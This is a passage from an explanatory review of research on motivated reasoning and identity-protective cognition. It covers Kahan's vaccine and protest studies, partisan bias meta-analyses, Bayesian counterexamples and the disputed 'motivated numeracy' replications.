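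That account describes which beliefs people end up with but gives few details of how they come to hold them. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose a mechanism in which people don't weigh the consequences of a belief. They model a person as something like a large language model, which continues a text according to patterns it has absorbed. In their theory, people act by completing a pattern, in effect asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one. Each frown or compliment a person receives, or sees someone else receive, makes some responses more likely and others less likely. After enough repetition the response becomes automatic, so she would doubt an unwelcome study of gun laws as readily as she lowers her voice indoors.

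Leibo and colleagues apply this to Kahan's work with an invented train of thought, in which a supporter of gun control calculates the correct answer to a problem and then finds reasons to dismiss it. This shows that their theory can describe such behaviour, but it isn't evidence that people reason this way. A learned habit and a close tracking of social penalties should have different effects in an anonymous online survey, where no friend can punish an answer. People who tracked penalties closely would have little reason to slant their answers there, while people acting from habit would still do so. Guess and Coppock's online participants did rate studies in a slanted way, which fits habit better than tracking, although prior beliefs could produce the same ratings.

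### How a fact becomes a badge of membership

Very few facts carry a social cost of this kind. Kahan and colleagues note that the American public is not polarised over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, whether mobile phone radiation is a health risk or whether a common currency works better than barter. On questions like these, people of all outlooks mostly end up agreeing with the best available evidence. (GM food is an exception, though not a partisan one.)

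The facts that divide people have no obvious connection with each other. Evidence about carbon dioxide has no bearing on whether concealed handguns increase crime, yet Kahan points out that the same groups oppose each other on both questions. He takes this clustering as a sign that the positions have become badges of group membership.

Kahan and Landrum argue that no fact is bound to become a badge of group identity, and that much depends on how the public first hears about it. They compare the vaccines for hepatitis B and the human papillomavirus (HPV), both sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended each vaccine for all children in the relevant group, which for HPV at first meant only girls of 11 and 12. Health administrators in one state after another added the hepatitis B vaccine to the list that schools require,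 as Medical Xpress (2013) describes, and there was no public controversy. More than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received it when state legislatures were fighting over the HPV vaccine.

The HPV vaccine was introduced differently because of decisions by its manufacturer, Merck. The company asked for fast-track approval, which limited the vaccine to girls and women because only they faced a risk serious enough to justify the speed, cervical cancer. After approval in 2006, journalists wrote about whether the vaccine would encourage promiscuity. Merck also paid for a campaign to make the vaccine compulsory for school, with lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for promoting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion.

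Merck also had a conservative ally in Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas. It agreed to make large contributions to his campaign, and he ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls. Reporters then uncovered the contributions, and the Texas legislature repealed the order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Dozens of states considered similar mandates, and all rejected them except Virginia, where Merck had agreed to open a factory.

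Kahan and Landrum argue that without this campaign, most parents would have heard about the vaccine from a paediatrician they had chosen and trusted. Instead, parents heard about it as a fight between religious conservatives and liberals, and judged their paediatricians by which side the doctors seemed to be on. An experiment by Kahan and others supports part of this account. People with opposing values disagreed most about the vaccine when fictional experts took the positions expected of people with their values. The disagreement disappeared when experts who seemed to share a participant's values argued for the side the participant was inclined to reject.

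The history is weaker evidence. It consists of two cases, and they differed in more than publicity, since a vaccine only for girls about to reach puberty might have upset people however Merck introduced it. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose approval if nobody tried to make the vaccine compulsory, which helps Kahan and Landrum's case. But the example fits poorly with Kahan's own argument about the personal harms and benefits of holding a belief, because a parent who is wrong about the HPV vaccine leaves her own daughter exposed to cancer. Perhaps parents give little weight to a small risk several decades away, or perhaps people protect group beliefs even when doing so harms them.

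Hepatitis B vaccination has become more contentious. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025) reports a late-2025 survey of 1,637 adults in which 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, including those who lean toward each party, said they would be likely to recommend the vaccine for a newborn in their household. Asked for the youngest age at which they would recommend it, 47% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans chose birth. Days later, a CDC advisory panel voted 8–3 to stop recommending the vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025) notes that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had appointed the panel's members.

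In 2013, Kahan warned, in remarks reported by Science 2.0, that describing childhood vaccination as one more partisan issue risked turning it into one. The new partisan gap supports his view that the facts about a vaccine do not determine its political meaning, since states had adopted this same vaccine without political conflict. However, most Republicans still favour it, and a single survey can't show when the split began.

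The panel's vote can't have started the fall in vaccination either, because the decline began around 2023, before the vote. *Newborn vaccination rates for hepatitis B drop sharply* (Chatlani, 2026) describes a study of more than 1.3 million infants in which the share vaccinated within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% in June 2026. The panel's decision is on hold pending legal challenges.

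Beliefs about climate change also seem to have become more of a badge of party identity over time, given how far the gap between the parties has widened in Gallup's polls. Politicians may be a large part of the reason, since most people never read a climate study but do hear what their own party's leaders say about climate change. They also hear the other party's leaders, and may reject a position because those leaders hold it. Pennycook and colleagues' comparison of three countries during the pandemic gives this idea some indirect support.

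But the gap would also grow if politicians were following their voters. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether politicians' statements came before the shifts in public opinion, and whether people change their minds when an experimenter randomly varies which party they see endorsing a position.

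## How people weigh experts and evidence, and whether motive explains it

Few people read research on climate physics or nuclear waste, so they rely on experts and have to decide who counts as one. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested whether people's groups influence this decision. They invented scientists with fixed credentials and varied only the position each scientist took on climate change, nuclear waste or guns. Participants were more willing to call a scientist an expert when the scientist took a position common among people with their values.

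This could explain how both sides of a dispute come to believe that science supports them. Suppose a woman who opposes burying nuclear waste hears from ten well-qualified scientists, seven of whom say this can be done safely. If she decides that five of those seven aren't real experts, she is left with a three-to-two majority against burial. She can respect science and sincerely report that most experts agree with her.

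The credentials didn't change, so participants can't have been reacting to better degrees on one side. But a scientist's conclusion is also evidence about their competence. If a distinguished astronomer announced that the Moon was hollow, most people would reasonably start to doubt the astronomer. Someone who is already confident that humans are warming the planet can doubt a dissenting climatologist for the same reason, without considering what her friends would think.

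### Watching the same protest

In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues ran a similar test on what people see, modelled on Hastorf and Cantril's study of the Princeton–Dartmouth football film. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against the police, who had broken up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked the way into a building, while the protesters said they had only been arguing passionately.

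All the participants watched the same video, but half believed it showed a protest against abortion outside a clinic. The other half believed it showed a protest outside a military recruitment centre against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then barred openly gay people from the armed forces.

Kahan wrote in a post for the Cultural Cognition Project that his team couldn't find stock footage that would pass for both events, because the two causes attract people who look very different. They got their footage when members of the Westboro Baptist Church, known for picketing against gay people, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2009 and drew a large counter-demonstration. The team took usable scenes from 90 minutes of footage and checked with judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either story.

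The table shows what share of each group said that the protesters were blocking pedestrians.

| Participant's outlook | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |

Each group's answers changed by between 21 and 35 points depending on what the protest was supposedly about. Hierarchical people saw less blocking than egalitarians at the clinic but much more at the recruitment centre, so they can't simply have been more tolerant of rowdy protest. Answers about whether protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces followed a similar pattern.

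However, "blocking" is a loose word. Two jurors could agree about where everyone stood and still disagree about whether that counts as blocking, and a juror who knows which answer will help her side may choose it for that reason. Prior beliefs about protesters could also affect the answer. Someone who has often read about anti-abortion activists obstructing clinics has some grounds for interpreting an ambiguous movement as obstruction. The experiment is good evidence that what a protest is about affects what people report seeing, but it doesn't show whether those people were protecting an identity.

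Real footage has the same problem. *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization* (2016) describes an experiment in which mock jurors learned about an encounter between a police officer and a citizen, some of them from video. Their existing attitudes towards the police influenced what they thought had happened, and video was not clearly better than testimony at reducing this effect. Such attitudes may come from a political group or from dealing with the police.

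The effect of a protest's cause also varies by issue. Reimer (2025) asked people how acceptable they found various protest actions, such as blocking a road, which is a question of value, not fact. Conservatives were somewhat more accepting of the same actions when the protesters wanted to restrict abortion than when they opposed restrictions. On defunding the police, though, conservatives found the actions equally unacceptable whichever side the protesters took. If group loyalty always biased judgment, they should have favoured their own side on this issue too.

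### The average size of partisan bias

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu, Clark and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was identical except for whether it supported or challenged their political side. The average correlation between seeing the supportive version and judging the information favourably was 0.245. With equal numbers seeing each version, that is a difference of about half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who saw the supportive version would give a higher rating than someone who saw the challenging version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

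Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255, and the pattern was similar across topics and methods. This counts against the view that only one side reasons this way. Baron and Jost disputed the conclusion in a 2019 critique, *False Equivalence*. In response, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* argued, among other things, that most scientists and laypeople consider such studies demonstrations of bias. That may be so, but wide agreement on calling the effect bias doesn't show what causes it.

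Ditto and colleagues define partisan bias as judging the same information more favourably when it supports one's political "beliefs or allegiances", but identity-protective cognition is about allegiances. Most of the 51 experiments could produce the same result if participants had no allegiance and only compared new information with what they already believed.

### How the same pattern can arise without a motive

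Druckman and McGrath (2019) and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) made this objection to research on motivated reasoning in general. Members of a political group tend to share factual beliefs and trust the same sources. So when Republicans and Democrats judge a study differently, the cause may be their different beliefs and trusted sources rather than a wish to reach a particular conclusion.

People usually believe what they want to be true, so either the belief or the desire could explain their judgments. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) call this the observational equivalence problem in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. Ditto and his co-authors now make the same point themselves in a 2025 article, quoted by Hutmacher and colleagues, which says that the "deep entanglement" of beliefs and desires affects all research on partisan bias.

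An invented example shows how much prior beliefs alone can affect how people judge an expert. Carla thinks there is an 80% chance that a certain gun law reduces crime, and Dave thinks there is a 20% chance. None of their friends care about guns. They both hear about a criminologist whose work they don't know. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that she is reliable, meaning that she is right 80% of the time, and a 50% chance that her conclusions are no better than a coin toss. She announces that the law works.

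Carla can now reconsider how reliable the criminologist is. A reliable criminologist would say that the law works if it does work and she gets it right, or if it doesn't work and she gets it wrong. By Carla's estimate, the probability of this is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The probability that a coin-tosser would say the law works is 0.5. Carla thought the two kinds of criminologist equally likely, so the probability that this one is reliable is now 0.68/(0.68 + 0.5), or about 58%.

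Dave does the same calculation with his own prior belief. He thinks a reliable criminologist would probably have said that the law doesn't work, and he puts the probability of her saying that it does at

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

For Dave, the probability that the criminologist is reliable falls to 0.32/(0.32 + 0.5), or about 39%. He and Carla started with the same opinion of her, but after one statement from her they are 19 percentage points apart.

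Both of them also become more confident that the law works. If it does work, the probability that the criminologist says so is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and if it doesn't, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Carla's odds rise from 4:1 to about 7.4:1, or 88%, and Dave's rise from 0.25:1 to about 0.46:1, or 32%. Dave moves by 12 percentage points and Carla by only 8, even though Dave is the one who now doubts the source.

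A researcher who asked them only whether the criminologist was a trustworthy expert would see the same sort of gap as in Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman's experiment. If Dave had also initially thought there was only a 10% chance that a university criminologist was reliable, the likelihood ratio would have been about 1.13, and his estimate would have risen from 20% to just 22%. He would have looked closed-minded even though he followed Bayes' theorem exactly.

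The example only shows that the pattern *can* arise without a motive. The real gaps might be larger than people's prior beliefs justify, and researchers can't check this unless they measure those beliefs. The example also takes Dave's 20% as given. If he arrived at that figure by dismissing unwelcome studies so that he could keep agreeing with his friends, identity-protective cognition had already shaped his belief before he heard from the criminologist.

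### Measuring beliefs and wishes separately

Some people support a policy but doubt that it works, while others think it works but oppose it on principle. Researchers can use such cases to separate beliefs from wishes. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto (2024), who asked participants whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy. Only some of them knew what the study had found.

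Ratings of a study by people who don't know its result are a useful baseline. If one person thinks a sample of 200 is adequate before hearing the result and another thinks it is too small after hearing an unwelcome one, the sample can't explain the difference. Celniker and Ditto found that prior beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased ratings. This is some of the better evidence that motives matter, but it doesn't settle the question. People may say a policy works because they want it to, or they may support it because they think it works. Wanting a favoured policy to succeed is also different from wanting to stay in good standing with a group.

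The economist Michael Thaler's news-trust design instead uses news that a person's prior beliefs can't help her judge. Suppose a researcher asks a Democrat to guess how much a murder rate changed under a Republican president, choosing a figure she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. She then receives a message saying that the true figure is higher. She knows that the source either always tells the truth or always says the opposite, but she doesn't know which.

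She estimated that a truthful source and a lying one each had a 50% chance of saying "higher". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so she has learned nothing about whether the source is truthful and should trust "higher" and "lower" equally. If she trusts "higher" more because it makes the Republican look bad, her prior belief about the murder rate can't explain the difference.

The design depends on her guess being an honest midpoint. If she privately thinks the rate went up a lot but gives a moderate figure to seem fair, a truthful source is more likely to send the message "higher", and she will seem biased when she isn't. She might also ignore the instructions and assume, from experience, that false news usually favours the other party.

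### Does thinking harder serve the group?

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tested the idea that people use careful thought to defend their political identity. They measured party and climate beliefs separately, and interfered with participants' thinking. If the idea is right, more opportunity to think should strengthen the influence of party, even among people with the same climate beliefs.

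The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans. Party and climate beliefs were only moderately correlated, at 0.34 and 0.44, and most Republicans in both samples accepted that humans are changing the climate. This let the researchers compare Republicans who accepted this with those who didn't.

Participants read six short arguments, three supporting the view that humans are causing harmful climate change and three opposing it, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with each. The arguments came from a website that collects both sides of public debates, and none of them mentioned a party or politician. One opposing argument, for example, cited studies suggesting that summers were warmer in Roman times than in the twentieth century.

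Some participants, chosen at random, memorised a pattern of five dots in a four-by-four grid before each argument, which kept their minds partly occupied. They then had 28 seconds to read and rate the argument, roughly the average time people in an earlier test had needed just to read one. The other participants had no dots to remember and no time limit.

In both experiments, time to think strengthened the influence of prior belief but not of party. People who accepted human-caused climate change rated arguments against it about 8 points lower when they had time to think. Doubters rated them 13 points higher in the first experiment and 10 points higher in the second. Republicans followed their own beliefs rather than their party's usual position. With time to think, those who accepted climate change agreed with the arguments against it about 6 points less, and those who doubted it agreed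 about 14 points more.

More thinking had no detectable effect on ratings of the supporting arguments. Bago and colleagues suspected that people had already heard these arguments and formed opinions of them. In a further survey of 4,733 people, the supporting arguments scored 53 out of 100 for familiarity, compared with 42 for the opposing ones. More thinking also increased the influence of prior belief by a larger amount when an argument was less familiar.

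These results count against Kahan's view by his own standard. Bago and colleagues note that he attributes judgments that depend on prior beliefs to confirmation bias, not to group identity.

Still, the experiments don't show that people were trying to be accurate. Someone who uses the extra time to invent excuses for what she already believes would give the same ratings as someone who honestly checks an argument against what she knows. Bago and colleagues accept this, although they think honest checking is the simpler explanation. They argue that people defending their beliefs should try hardest against familiar arguments, on topics where their views are strongest, but thinking made the most difference with unfamiliar arguments. This is reasonable but indirect, since people might have an excuse ready for a familiar argument and need time to find one for a new argument.

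Party also had some influence that prior beliefs did not explain. Republicans and Democrats with similar climate beliefs still rated the arguments differently, clearly in the first experiment and with borderline statistical significance in the second. Perhaps group loyalty works through quick gut reactions, so extra thinking adds nothing. That would fit Kahan's claim that the process is unconscious, but not his claim that people also use careful analysis to serve their group. The remaining difference could also come from imprecise measurement. The researchers measured climate beliefs with one question in the first experiment and two in the second, and people who give the same answer may still believe different things.

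Accounting for prior beliefs can also hide the influence of identity. If a man became a climate sceptic years ago because everyone at his church was one, his scepticism is now a prior belief. Comparing him only with equally sceptical people removes the church's effect from the results. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that party may shape people's beliefs indirectly, for instance by influencing which news they follow. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about how people respond to a new argument than about how they formed their existing beliefs.

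Whether motive explains these judgments matters in practice. If people judge arguments honestly but start from mistaken beliefs, accurate information should help in the long run, and much of the blame for climate denial belongs to those who spread false information. Just telling people to think harder would not help, because extra thought moved the doubters further from the scientific consensus.

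### Whether evidence drives groups apart

In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiments, people on both sides changed their views in the direction of the evidence, and Alexander Coppock's other research on persuasion suggests that this is usual. Identity-protective cognition might instead be expected to move opposed groups in opposite directions when they see the same evidence.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people are immune to unwelcome facts, but weaker evidence against a motive. Dave, who moved from 20% to 32% when he heard the criminologist, had no motive to resist her. Suppose Ed also starts at 20%, but his friends hate the gun law, and he unconsciously applies a likelihood ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.86. His estimate still rises, to about 25%.

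To detect Ed's bias, a researcher would have to compare how far people move as well as in which direction. Treating the evidence equally means multiplying the odds by the same number, so people who start at different probabilities will usually move by different numbers of points. Carla moved from 80% to 88%, which multiplied her odds by about 1.83. A sceptic who also moved 8 points, from 20% to 28%, would have multiplied their odds by only 1.56. In many experiments, researchers can't make this comparison because they ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, and nobody knows how to convert "somewhat agree" into odds.

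According to Hutmacher and colleagues, several experiments found that people change their beliefs more in response to welcome information than to unwelcome information. Critics replied that the design of the experiments could create this difference artificially, and defenders of the finding have answered them. Sommer and colleagues (2024) suggest that wishes may affect only the earlier steps of choosing evidence and judging its quality, and not the final step of revising a belief. In that case, Ed would revise his opinion sincerely, having already decided that the criminologist's work was poor.

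Guess and Coppock found no sign of backlash, also called a backfire effect, and even a real case would not prove that a motive was at work. Suppose Dave is 20% confident that a law works, and he believes that a certain criminologist works for a lobby group and is right only 30% of the time. If she says the law works, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and his confidence should fall to about 10%. To show that a backlash came from identity, a researcher would also need to know what people thought of the source beforehand.

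People's resistance to unwelcome evidence also seems to have limits. Hutmacher and colleagues cite research by Redlawsk and others (2010) suggesting that people who meet an overwhelming amount of it may reach a tipping point and change their minds. This fits Kunda's view that people need to be able to justify their conclusions, at least to themselves.

### The case for keeping motive in the explanation

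The critics reject treating a slanted judgment as sufficient proof of a motive, but they have mostly not claimed that motives have no effect. Hutmacher and colleagues quote Tappin, Pennycook and Rand as saying that their criticism does "not imply that reasoning is unaffected by motivation". Hutmacher and colleagues themselves have no doubt that motivated reasoning exists, and they think that motives and prior beliefs probably both contribute.

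One of their reasons is that researchers have repeatedly found the basic effect across different topics and methods. This is good evidence that people judge welcome information more favorably. But it doesn't help much in choosing between explanations, because repeating an experiment that can't separate the effects of beliefs from those of wishes only confirms the pattern. Celniker and Ditto's results are more relevant, as are experiments in which feedback about bias or rewards for accuracy reduced the slant. However, the effect of rewards is as hard to interpret here as in surveys, because rewards may just make people think harder.

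Even when a motive biases how people judge evidence, that motive may not be identity protection. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a coffee drinker who hears about a study finding that coffee is unhealthy. He might doubt the study because he enjoys coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how he sees himself. Some psychologists think such cases always involve a person's self-image. However, experiments on trial-and-error learning have found similar biases in abstract tasks unrelated to anyone's identity. Nobody yet knows whether these biases and political ones have a common cause.

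It is also unclear which identity researchers should measure. A broad one, such as being conservative, may explain why people's views on guns, climate change and the death penalty tend to go together. But some conservatives strongly support action on climate change, and their ideology poorly predicts which climate studies they will want to believe. Their attitudes toward climate change would predict their judgments better, but those attitudes are harder to distinguish from prior beliefs.

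Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, offer a mathematical model in which the choice between motive and belief is less stark. In their model, people weigh how useful a belief is to them, socially as well as practically, against the mental cost of changing it. They measure the cost with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a claim that a person rated at probability *p* and now rates at probability *q*, the cost is

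*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The formula gives a penalty of about 0.04 for moving from 20% to 32%, as Dave did, and about 0.83, roughly 20 times as much, for moving from 20% to 80%. Bayes' theorem already balances fitting the evidence against staying close to the prior. In the model, people depart from it when they give too much weight to staying close to the prior, or when a belief appeals to them for reasons other than its accuracy.

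In Hyland and Albarracin's model, simulated people showed confirmation bias and opposed groups drifted apart. The model shows how a social motive could be built into a precise theory of belief. But critics explain the same patterns with prior beliefs and trust alone, so the patterns can't show which theory is right.

A more direct test would change the motive without changing people's prior beliefs. Hyland and Albarracin describe some research that comes close. American partisans overestimated how harshly their own side would react to a dissenting opinion by a large margin, about 0.87 standard deviations. Prompting people to think about their past loyalty to the group made them less worried about punishment and more willing to express a changed opinion.

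People may be willing to say something without being willing to believe it. To test belief, a researcher could use the same prompt to have people think about their past loyalty to the group, then ask them to rate a study with an unwelcome result. The prompt adds no information about guns or the climate, so if the ratings became fairer, prior beliefs would be a poor explanation for the bias, and fear of the group a much better one.

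## Whether better reasoners are more biased

Contrary to the science comprehension account, some surveys have found that Democrats and Republicans who know more about science disagree more than those who know less. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres describe two well-known examples in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*. Kahan and others found in 2012 that being better with numbers was associated with more concern about climate change among Democrats but less among Republicans. Drummond and Fischhoff found in 2017 that people with greater science literacy were more divided over stem cell research, the Big Bang and evolution.

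Kahan and colleagues think skilled reasoners are better at defending their group's position. If so, teaching people more science would not settle the dispute over climate change. But these surveys only show correlations. People who read a lot about science probably also follow politics, so they may simply be more likely to know which answer their party favours.

### Seventeen scientific issues

Pennycook and his co-authors suspected that researchers had drawn general conclusions from a few unusual topics. They asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 scientific issues that people in a pilot survey had considered politically divisive, including vaccines, nuclear power, GM food and homeopathy.

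The researchers also gave each person a score for "cognitive sophistication". It combined a set of trick questions, a questionnaire about willingness to change one's mind in response to evidence, and a test of whether people find meaningless sentences profound. (One of the sentences was "Imagination is inside exponential space time events".)

The parties disagreed much less than the pilot participants had expected. Only two issues, global warming and a question about biological sex, had a correlation above 0.2 with political views in both samples. Basic knowledge of science was the most consistent predictor of what people believed.

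If people use their reasoning skills to serve their party, greater sophistication should go with more acceptance of the science in one party and less in the other. This pattern appeared on no issue in the first sample, but it appeared on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang in the second. The correlation between sophistication and belief in global warming was 0.40 among Democrats and −0.16 among Republicans. On vaccines it was 0.46 among Democrats and 0.48 among Republicans. Of the 68 correlations, counting each party in each sample separately, 40 were significantly positive and six were significantly negative.

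People who reason well usually accept the science, whichever party they support. This is less of a problem for Kahan than it may seem, because he thinks very few facts become badges of group membership. When the parties mostly agree on an issue, there is no party position to defend. The question about biological sex is a better test, because it divided people by politics about as strongly as global warming did. In the second sample, sophistication was associated with the scientific answer among Democrats (0.29) but had almost no association with it among Republicans (0.04).

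Pennycook and colleagues don't count a result like this as support for Kahan, since under his theory skilled reasoners should move towards their own side's answer, not stay put. But the parties are still further apart among people who reason well, so better reasoning doesn't bring them together on this issue, even if identity protection isn't the reason.

The reversals on global warming, evolution and the Big Bang also call for some caution. Nearly half of the second sample failed at least one attention check, and the researchers kept these people in, though they found very similar correlations among those who passed. In two further experiments, they asked people to judge arguments about climate change in a partisan way, and the better reasoners were, if anything, less polarised than the others.

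### Cognitive reflection

Kahan ran an experiment on this question in 2013, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is meant to measure whether people stop to check their first thought. Each problem in the test has an obvious answer that is wrong. A similar problem is to say what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place. Many people first think of "first", but the answer is second.

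Kahan and colleagues reported that people with higher scores showed a stronger tendency to accept evidence when it suited their politics and dismiss it when it didn't. The evidence contained no numbers, but it was complicated enough that a careless reader could miss its political implications. The result could therefore mean that reflective people worked harder to defend their side, or just that they were more likely to notice which side the evidence favoured.

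### The skin cream problem

The best-known experiment on the subject used a problem with a right answer. Participants read that researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes, and that rashes sometimes get better or worse without treatment. They saw a table like this one and had to say whether the rashes of people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those of people who didn't.

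| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Most people take one of two shortcuts, both of which suggest that the cream works. Some look only at the top row, where about three times as many users got better as got worse. Others look only at the left-hand column, where more people got better with the cream than without it.

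The first shortcut ignores what happened to people who didn't use the cream, and the second ignores the fact that the two groups were of different sizes. The right method is to compare the share of each group that got better:

With the cream: 223/(223 + 75) = 223/298 ≈ 75%

Without the cream: 107/(107 + 21) = 107/128 ≈ 84%

People who used the cream did worse. The researchers swapped the column headings for half of the participants who got this problem, so that 223 users got worse and 75 got better. The right answer was then that the cream helped, since 25% of users got better compared with 16% of non-users, but both shortcuts suggested that it did harm.

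Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. The rows grouped cities by whether they had banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns by whether crime had fallen or risen. The researchers again swapped the headings for some participants. A table showing that the ban reduced crime was concordant evidence for liberal Democrats, meaning that the correct reading fitted their group's usual position, and discordant evidence for conservative Republicans, because it conflicted with theirs.

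### The original experiment

In spring 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave each of 1,111 American adults one of the four versions and a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason well with numbers. Overall, 59% got the problem wrong, which is worse than random guessing. Among those who saw the skin cream version, only 48% of the more numerate half got it right, compared with 75% of roughly the top tenth, who had answered at least seven numeracy questions correctly.

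Politics made no meaningful difference to the skin cream answers. It made a large difference to the gun answers, and a larger one among people who were good with numbers. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that, among people who got seven numeracy questions right, those who saw a gun table that fit their politics were 45 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those who saw one that conflicted with their politics. For people who got three right, the gap was 25 points.

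The gap grew because numeracy helped people much more when the evidence fit their politics. When the table showed that the ban had reduced crime, a highly numerate liberal Democrat was 32 points more likely to read it correctly than a less numerate one. When it showed that the ban had increased crime, the advantage was 11 points and not statistically significant. For conservative Republicans, the advantage was 21 points when the evidence fit their politics and 3 points when it didn't.

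Kahan and his co-authors explain this pattern by arguing that people make more effort when they dislike the answer that mental shortcuts suggest. Suppose a numerate Democrat sees that crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75. The shortcuts suggest that the ban backfired. She doesn't want to believe this, so she checks the percentages and finds that the ban seems to have helped. If the headings are swapped, the shortcuts suggest that the ban worked. She likes this answer and stops there, although it is wrong. A less numerate Democrat also dislikes the first result but is less able to find the mistake.

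The researchers argue that people can't simply have picked their party's answer without looking at the data. If they had, less numerate people would have done as well as everyone else when the data supported their party's position, but they did worse.

The main result was imprecise, however. The 45-point and 25-point gaps differed by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been anywhere from about 4 to 36 points. Only about one participant in ten answered seven or more numeracy questions correctly, and half of these got the skin cream version. Unexpectedly, people of average politics and numeracy were also 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed that the gun ban had increased crime. Kahan and his colleagues suspect that many participants, whatever their politics, already expected such a ban to fail.

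### The dispute over replications

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, reported failing to replicate the finding. Few of their 55 participants were conservative. Kahan objected by email that the sample was too small and too alike in numeracy and ideology. If nearly everyone in a study is liberal and good with numbers, there are too few people to compare them with.

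The emails appear in *Failure of failure to replicate*, a 2018 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Sloman at first agreed that the study was not a failed replication of any specific study of Kahan's, but later stood by the published wording. Gelman sided with Kahan, and a sample of 55 is weak evidence against a result from 1,111 people.

Kahan and Ellen Peters replied in a 2017 paper that reported a successful replication with 1,596 participants. They argued that a fair test needs a large sample that represents typical Americans, and suggested that failed replications might result from small samples of people who were easy to recruit.

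Independent researchers have mostly failed to find the effect, including in some large samples. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent success, an Australian study of climate change by Nurse and Grant, along with six failures and three mixed results. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favourable count of four successes, including Kahan and Peters's own replication and the experiments by Khanna and Sood that paid people for correct answers.

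Connor and colleagues' own experiment used a table about whether stricter entry rules for immigrants reduce radicalisation. People were worse at reading the table when it conflicted with their worldview, but numeracy did not make this bias larger or smaller. The researchers could afford only 746 of the 1,600 participants they had planned, so they might have missed a small effect. All participants had also spent ten minutes researching the subject online first, which could have changed how they approached the problem.

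*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) had a much larger sample of 3,000. It found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias, according to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024). *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) reports two more failures to replicate the effect, by Baker and colleagues (2020) and by Lind and colleagues. In Lind's study, which was about refugees and crime, 69% of people read the table correctly when it agreed with their ideology, compared with 51% when it didn't.

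| Study | Participants | Political topic | Did people favour their own side? | Were numerate people more biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Gun ban | Yes | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Gun ban | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 | Climate change | Yes | Yes |
| Ballarini and Sloman | 55 | Several | Yes | No |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 | Gun ban and others | Yes | No |
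| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Immigration rules | Yes | No |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 | Gun ban | Yes | Not in general |
| Lind and colleagues | 1,015 | Refugees and crime | Yes | No, if anything less |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Five topics | Yes | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 | Gun ban | Yes | Not by party |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 974 and 1,004 | Muslim prayer rooms | Yes | No |

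People in all of these studies were better at reading data that suited their side, but most of the later researchers could not reproduce the finding that more numerate people showed more of this bias.

### A large representative sample

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to meet Kahan and Peters's objection. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 Americans from AmeriSpeak, a probability-based panel. Its organisers select people at random from a list that covers the national population, whereas many online studies rely on volunteers. Before starting, the researchers checked with a co-author of the original experiment, who agreed that the panel would be representative enough. The sample was also twice as large as the original.

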